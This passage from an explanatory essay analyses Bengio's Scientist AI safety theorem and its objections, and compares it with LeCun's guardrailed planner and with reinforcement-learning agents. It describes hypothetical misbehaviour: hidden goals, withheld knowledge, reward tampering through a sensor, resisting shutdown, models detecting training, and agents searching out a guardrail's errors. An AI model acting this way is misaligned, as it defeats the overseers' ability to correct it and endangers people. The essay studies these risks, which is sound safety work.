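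### What the safety theorem proves

If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, its safety would depend on whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The theorem covers Predictors that are still imperfectly trained. Under its definition, a Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it does not.

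Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. At every step of training:

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

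The proof shows that at most a fraction C × R of the trained Predictors in each band are dangerous, so the same limit applies to all the bands together. If one random Predictor in a million is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most 0.1%. If training could make them a million times as common, the limit would be 100%, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

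Everything therefore depends on C and R, which nobody can calculate directly. LawZero calls the paper a "formal safety case" in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but the researchers describe their arguments as "semi-formal".

Their case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 crucial replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

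The researchers stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the fraction can be very different. If a single misunderstanding, for example of what emotional dependence looks like, causes all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction is 1%.

An appendix makes the argument geometrically. Suppose a Predictor's errors fall at random across 1,000 questions, ten of which are critical to safety. Those ten account for 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they account for 10% or more is about 6 × 10^-18. The appendix's formula would put that chance below 10^-31, but it swaps the two arguments of a KL divergence. Errors in a trained network are not random like this, and the researchers accept that the advantage can disappear if the dangerous errors are among those that affect the loss least.

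They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They suggest testing the claim that R is small by looking for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem also leaves out several kinds of risk:

- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power
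- misuse by people, and inputs that attackers design to fool the system
- data that someone has chosen in order to make the posterior itself harmful
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting
- dangers that the posterior does not recognise

The last exclusion exists because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimate. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, the theorem does not count a Predictor as dangerous when its answers lead people to use the chemical.

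Small risks can also add up. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but the theorem's limit covers everything the system does. If each answer could raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and these increases accumulate, a thousand answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system must show separately that its answers are safe in combination.

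### Objections and replies

Several objections that the two papers address come from researchers who publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety. One is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. A network may encode information that is missing from its answers, for instance because it has learned to output what a person would believe.

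Bengio and colleagues reply that a user can ask the Predictor whether a claim is true, separately from what people say about it. The statements in an explanation also affect the final probability, so a false justification should create inconsistencies that training penalises. They concede that this works only for knowledge that the system can put into words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk for FAR.AI, Bengio accepted that the problem was not fully solved. He argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

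The claim about lying depends on whether the network learns that the factual form of a statement means "this is true". Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data would be claims, so few examples would pair the factual form with a confirmed answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the right meaning because one fact can explain many claims, as the roundness of the Earth explains what sailors, pilots and astronomers have written. They call this an assumption that needs testing, and suggest checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a question is reworded.

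A second objection comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that training can produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal that nobody rewarded. The reply is again that harmful behaviour would need a rare pattern of coordinated errors, which nothing in training favours. This is less convincing if goal-seeking machinery helps with prediction. A Predictor has to forecast what people and AI agents will do, and a network may do that best by planning as they would. Training would then favour planning because it improves accuracy. A network can plan as someone else would without having a goal of its own, but C would be small only if such planning rarely led to one.

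Christiano raised a different worry in 2016, that some theories in a Bayesian posterior might contain agents with their own aims. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied that adding hidden goals to a theory makes it longer. Ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and a complex plan would need far more. But Christiano had in mind a short program that generates a whole universe, whose inhabitants deliberately imitate our data to influence whoever uses the predictions. Those agents are not added to an otherwise correct theory, so counting extra bits does not fully answer him. The 2025 paper says this threat needs more research. The 2026 paper adds that if such a theory became probable, it would also predict harm, which should make the guardrail more cautious.

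Experiments have not yet settled any of these disputes. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and the one experimental study on LawZero's research page tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, called dropout, during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. The result supports the worry about current models, but the study did not test Scientist AI.

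### What remains of the earlier research

The table compares the designs with earlier work. "Documented" means that at least one of the two papers cites the earlier work for that purpose. None of these links relies on people's later recollections.

| Earlier idea | Counterpart in Scientist AI | Main change | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier in the consciousness prior | Predictor | Also judges claims that nobody can check | Resemblance |
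| Attention that selects a few variables | Explainer | Selects statements to help with a given question | Resemblance |
| System 1 and system 2 | Quick answers and answers with explanations | One Predictor does both | Documented |
| Causal variables learned from raw data | Variables named by sentences | Language supplies the variables | Documented |
| GFlowNets that sample causal graphs | World model of 2025 | Theories in language instead of small graphs | Documented |
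| Chains of thought as latent variables | Explainer | Each step is a statement with a probability | Documented |
| Sleep phase of the Helmholtz machine | Synthetic training data in 2025 | Causal theories generate the examples | Resemblance |

Neither paper cites "The Consciousness Prior", although the 2025 paper cites Goyal and Bengio, who developed the prior's ideas. The 2026 design still closely resembles the prior, since Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor as a verifier for each statement in an explanation. But the precedents Fornasiere and colleagues name for separating the two roles are proof systems and reinforcement learning methods in which one network acts and another evaluates.

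The Explainer also avoids the 2017 problem of the white wall, which is easy to predict but not worth thinking about. It starts from a question, so it can look for statements that change or clarify the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the result as an "information bottleneck", because predictions must pass through a small causal model that people can read. The bottleneck's main purpose is now to make hidden goals easier to notice, rather than to find useful concepts as in 2017.

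The biggest departure from causal representation learning is that ordinary words already name the variables. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network will learn the intended meanings because each word has to make sense in many contexts. This assumption replaces that field's theorems about recovering the right variables. A network could use the word "harm" fluently, yet its estimates could still fail to track what people mean by harm in situations that nobody has described.

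GFlowNets have lost most of their explicit role. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed them for sampling theories, training the inference machine, generating explanations and choosing informative experiments. The 2026 paper refers to them only by citing Deleu and colleagues' causal graphs as an early implementation and Hu and colleagues' chains of thought as a parallel to the Explainer. It describes training as removing inconsistencies between probabilities, and cites work by Oliver Richardson, one of its authors.

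The new requirements would still allow a GFlowNet. The training objective must reach zero only at the exact posterior, and a GFlowNet's loss can do this. Its "reward" would not break consequence invariance, because the program calculates it from the prior and the fixed data, not from anything that happens in the world. The method suits the Explainer better than the Predictor, because a network can build an explanation step by step, while the Predictor only has to return a number.

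## Why did similar world-model programmes reach opposite conclusions about agency?

Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, but Bengio did much of the research behind it with agents in mind. The 2017 version of "The Consciousness Prior" introduces its equations "in the context of a learning agent" and refers readers to the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. A good thought was supposed to help the agent choose actions as well as make predictions. Bengio also recommended testing the prior on an agent that rewards itself for discovering how its environment works.

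A related project from his group treated action as a source of concepts. *Independently Controllable Features* (2017), which "The Consciousness Prior" cites, and its successor *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) start from the fact that people can often move one object without disturbing the rest. The program learns a set of features that describe what it sees and, for each feature, a policy that should change that feature and no other. It scores each attempt by its selectivity:

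selectivity of feature k = |change in feature k| / Σ |change in each feature|

If pushing a cup changes one feature by 0.9 and all the others by a total of 0.1, the selectivity is 0.9. The program uses this number as a reward, so it learns which features to represent and how to control them at the same time.

In the simplest test, the program was given images of a small square on a 12-by-12-pixel grid and could move the square in four directions. It learned features that tracked the square's horizontal and vertical position without being given these coordinates. An ordinary autoencoder reproduced the images but did not separate the two coordinates. The method still worked when up to half of the program's moves failed or went in a random direction. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018), with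 Bengio as the last author, presented a later version.

Goyal and Bengio made a broader case for agency in their paper on inductive biases. In a later revision, they suggested that deep learning may need "more notions about agency, reasoning and causality", even for tasks such as image recognition that involve no choice of action. They reasoned that causal structure describes how data change under interventions, and that a learner that acts keeps causing such changes. They wanted researchers to train systems in changing environments that the systems could control, instead of on fixed datasets.

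In all these papers, actions are valuable because they produce informative data. A learner can use such data without preferring any outcome, and someone else can take the actions. In the 2022 work on images of balls, for example, an experimenter held one coordinate fixed and the program only analysed the pictures. Bengio could therefore later give up rewards without giving up causal models. He told 80,000 Hours that in about 2023 he showed a slide reading only "Reinforcement learning is evil" to a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers.

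### LeCun's planner

LeCun started from a similar view of what AI lacked. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He answered that the teenager already has a world model, which predicts that taking a bend too fast will end badly, so the teenager doesn't need to try it. He wanted machines to learn such models largely by observation, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous.

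A driver needs to predict what other cars will do but not how every leaf beside the road will move. LeCun therefore proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the future instead of every pixel. One encoder summarises a piece of video, and another summarises the piece that follows. A predictor then estimates the second summary from the first. An extra latent variable represents what the first piece doesn't determine, such as whether a car will turn left or right.

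During this training, both encoders could easily learn to give the same output for every video, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. This resembles the white-wall problem from "The Consciousness Prior", in which the easiest predictions are the least useful. LeCun's remedy, explained in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), is to also train each summary to keep as much information as possible about its video, and to limit how much information the extra variable can carry.

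Bengio's 2017 abstract had also proposed predicting in an abstract space instead of in pixels. He expected the high-level concepts in that space to depend strongly on one another, whereas one method for training LeCun's JEPA makes the parts of a summary as independent as possible. The shared idea of predicting in an abstract space does not show that either man borrowed from the other, and LeCun wrote that many authors had already formulated almost all the ideas in his paper.

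LeCun's world model, however, is one part of an agent. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module adds up the "discomfort" of those states.
5. The actor revises the sequence until the total cost is low, carries out the first action and starts again.

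Engineers have long controlled machines in a similar way, through model-predictive control. The main difference, according to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), is that LeCun's agent learns its world model. LeCun compares the agent's slow planning to system 2. For familiar tasks, a faster network learns to reproduce the planner's choices in a single pass, which he compares to system 1 and calls amortized inference.

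The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ u_i × IC_i(s) + Σ v_j × TC_j(s)

The intrinsic costs (IC) are hard-wired drives. LeCun's examples include avoiding damage, curiosity, enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. The trainable costs (TC) predict future intrinsic costs. He wrote that learning must never alter the intrinsic costs, or the agent's behaviour could drift. LeCun (2023) described guardrail objectives as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety" in slides for a talk at MIT. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

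Suppose a hospital robot can carry a tray past a patient in 20 seconds or take a longer route in 35. Each second adds one penalty point, and a guardrail objective adds 100 more if the robot comes within a metre of anyone. The short route totals 120 points and the long one 35, so the robot takes the long route. It can make this choice without a rule for that corridor or an example of a collision.

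LeCun has kept to this plan. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, he still describes planning as choosing a target state and searching for actions that lead to it. By then he had left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs. It raised S$1.3 billion in 2026, according to Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, which quotes LeCun as calling his approach "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models. AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", and names industrial control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses, but the site gives no results from tests of those guardrails.

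### The argument from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook Bengio cited in 2017, put much more weight on action. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that AI is running out of high-quality human data, and that imitation cannot take it far beyond what people already know. A system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. To find the error, it would have to make predictions, act on them and see what happened.

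Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton wanted agents to learn in a similar way from long streams of experience in the world, guided by rewards measured there. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The user would say what mattered, and the system would adjust its reward if the user was unhappy with the results.

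AlphaProof shows that experience can produce knowledge missing from human text, but a proof checker is an unusually safe source of feedback. Flattery and threats cannot change its result, and a wrong proof harms nobody. By contrast, an assistant rewarded for a low heart rate could earn the reward by interfering with the sensor. Consequence invariance would forbid such a reward because the reward depends on the effects of the system's outputs.

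Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also saw some safety benefits, since an agent that notices people's distress could change course, and users could gradually correct a bad reward before it did much damage. But correction works only while the agent accepts it, and the coffee-fetching robot Russell described in the 2019 debate has a reason to resist, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

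### Can people specify a safe goal?

Bengio and LeCun disagreed directly in February 2026, when Bengio argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without having goals. In a post reproduced by the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun called his own recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". He wanted systems that could only fulfil the goals people gave them, within guardrails. Both think large language models are unsafe, partly because they imitate people. Bengio thinks the models pick up human goals through imitation, whereas LeCun thinks they are unsafe because they have no objectives at all.

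Hard-wiring a cost prevents the agent from rewriting it, but doesn't ensure that the cost measures the right thing. The cost module receives only a description of the current state from the perception module, or of a future state from the world model. If the perception module fails to detect the patient in the corridor, the short route appears to cost only 20 points, and the robot takes it. Distance is fairly easy to measure, but to make an agent find people's pain unpleasant, a fixed circuit would have to recognise pain in a description whose format the agent learns for itself.

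The 2022 design has another gap. The intrinsic costs are fixed, but a separate module, the configurator, sets their weights so that the agent can shift its focus between subgoals. If the configurator lowered the guardrail's weight from 1 to 0.1, the corridor penalty would fall from 100 points to 10. The short route's cost would then be 30 points, and the robot would pass close to the patient. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open problems. LeCun could close this gap by fixing the safety terms' weights too, and his later phrase "immutable objective terms" may imply that.

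Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to write a function that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, at least where people and society are involved. He would instead have the system weigh the plausible interpretations of a description of harm in ordinary language, as in his 2024 proposal. If an action is harmful under interpretations with a combined probability of 50%, the estimated risk is about 50% and the guardrail blocks the action.

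People still have to choose the description and the acceptable level of risk. Bengio's approach also relies on a network having learned what the words mean, just as LeCun's relies on a network to perceive the patient. Bengio's has the advantage that uncertainty about the meaning of "harm" raises the estimated risk, whereas a fixed formula gives an equally definite answer whether it is right or wrong.

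### Does understanding require action?

LeCun's position here is closer to Bengio's than their exchange suggests. He told Manyika that an intelligent system should act when it is unsure what will happen, much as babies throw toys from a highchair to test whether everything falls. But he also pointed to astronomy. Astronomers can't move a planet to see what happens, yet they can predict the planets' paths, and the task became much simpler once they put the Sun at the centre.

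Some mathematical results might seem to favour agents. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that makes the best decision under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. If its decisions are only nearly the best, the model is approximate. The proof covers tasks in which the decision does not alter the facts it depends on, as when a doctor prescribes a drug for a disease the patient already has.

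"Learned" here means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose antibiotics are worth giving to a group of patients only if more than 15% of them have pneumonia. An experimenter replaces a growing share of the patients with people who have bronchitis, and tells the agent how many. If the agent always decides correctly, and stops giving antibiotics once the experimenter has replaced half of the patients, 30% of the original group must have had pneumonia. Changing other variables, such as fever, would reveal whether the agent treats them as causes or symptoms.

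*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals, each with several steps. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and an agent can meet its goal in two ways. It can make one opening move and then succeed at most r times in ten attempts, or make a different opening move and then succeed more than r times. If r is 6, the second option has a 65% chance of working. If r is 7, the first has a 62% chance. A competent agent therefore switches its opening move between 6 and 7, which reveals that it expects about seven successes in ten. More attempts make the estimate more precise. The paper also proves that agents that can handle only one-step goals need not contain a world model.

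Both theorems show that a capable agent must have a world model. They do not show that anything with a world model must be an agent, or that only an agent can learn one. A printed tide table, for example, contains the knowledge of tides that a harbour pilot needs, but it is not an agent.

A learner generally cannot determine causal direction from records gathered under fixed conditions, so someone has to intervene. The learner can use the results no matter who intervenes. Bengio plans to train on records of what any person or program did and what happened next.

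The stronger argument for acting is that it reduces the data a learner needs. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds causes a reaction. A chemist who can test mixtures can rule out half of the remaining compounds each time, and so finds the right one in ten tests. A learner with only an archive of tests on single compounds, in random order, needs 512 of them for an even chance that the right one is included. Bengio replies that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most. People could then run that experiment, or an agent could do so after a guardrail has checked it for harm.

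The 2024 paper also proves the converse, that the correct causal model is enough to work out the best decisions for any goal in the class the paper considers, under the same kinds of change. This result is less favourable to Bengio's proposal because it implies that an accurate predictor supplies most of what an agent needs, and a user only has to add a goal.

### An agent built from the Predictor

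In his post, LeCun also wrote that no system could do anything useful without an objective. This is true if "objective" means the quantity that training minimises, and the Predictor has such an objective. But a system can minimise its forecasting errors without preferring any particular future. Bengio gives the example of a climate model, which does not favour one temperature over another.

Bengio thinks this difference disappears if training rewards accuracy on future events. He told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles assumed this kind of training. An oracle trained this way could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, for instance by getting people to kill one another. Consequence invariance should remove that incentive.

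Even if that works, most customers want AI that does things. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised this problem and the old criticism that anyone can easily turn an oracle into an agent. Bengio now intends to turn one into an agent himself, with safeguards. He admitted he could have explained his plans better, because his talks had concentrated on predictors without goals.

His agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose a company asks the agent to get a lower price from a supplier, and the guardrail's limit is a 1% risk of serious harm (an invented figure).

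| Plan | Chance of a lower price | Estimated risk of serious harm | Margin of error (percentage points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a longer contract | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2 | allowed |
| Threaten to publish the supplier's private records | 85% | 40% | 5 | blocked |
| Let an untested program negotiate | 90% | 0.5% | 4 | blocked, because the risk could be 4.5% |

The agent offers the longer contract, although the other plans are more likely to get a lower price. The third plan's estimated risk alone is within the limit, but the guardrail blocks the plan because the Predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its own answers is.

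A clever agent might still find the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that submits a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. Bengio called it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against an agent trained to defeat it. In his design, one network would both choose actions and estimate harm. The developers would control the training of both functions and avoid pushing the agent to optimise where the harm estimates are unreliable. The agent would then not be trained to defeat the guardrail, but any search for the highest-scoring plan still tends to select plans that the network has scored too highly.

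Bengio said the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety argument could be extended to such an agent. The argument LawZero published three months later does not cover agents built on the Predictor, so the guarantee for the agent is still only planned.

Wiblin also doubted that a system trained to judge statements would be good at practical tasks. Until recently, he noted, language models with extensive scientific knowledge were poor at using web pages. Bengio proposed including records of actions and their consequences in the training data. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the effects of actions and uses those predictions to choose among them. To learn from its own later experience, the agent would need retraining or some method of continual learning, which other laboratories are also trying to develop.

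An agent that can compete with the best commercial systems would need about as much computing power, which Bengio said LawZero could not afford. The guarantees also require training from scratch. He hopes that small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-scale version. He argues that the design can use the same network architectures as existing models and much of the same data, so it should not cost much more to train. He also thinks its more structured reasoning could make it more capable. If he is right on both points, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it. So far, no working agent exists to compare with commercial ones.

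The agentic plan brings Bengio much closer to LeCun. Both would use a learned model to predict an action's effects, compare them with a stated goal, and reject plans that look harmful. An agent that pursues a user's goal has a goal, even if the Predictor inside it has none. LeCun's agent would also have permanent drives, such as curiosity and a liking for human company, that influence it whatever the task. Bengio wants the model itself to have no drives and would add goals only when someone uses it to choose actions.

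LeCun and Bengio also disagree about how much proof people need before they let such systems act. LeCun told Manyika that people would direct AI systems cleverer than themselves, much as professors direct brilliant doctoral students, and that "we will still be their boss". Before anyone builds a superintelligent agent, Bengio wants strong mathematical assurance that it will not pursue goals of its own.
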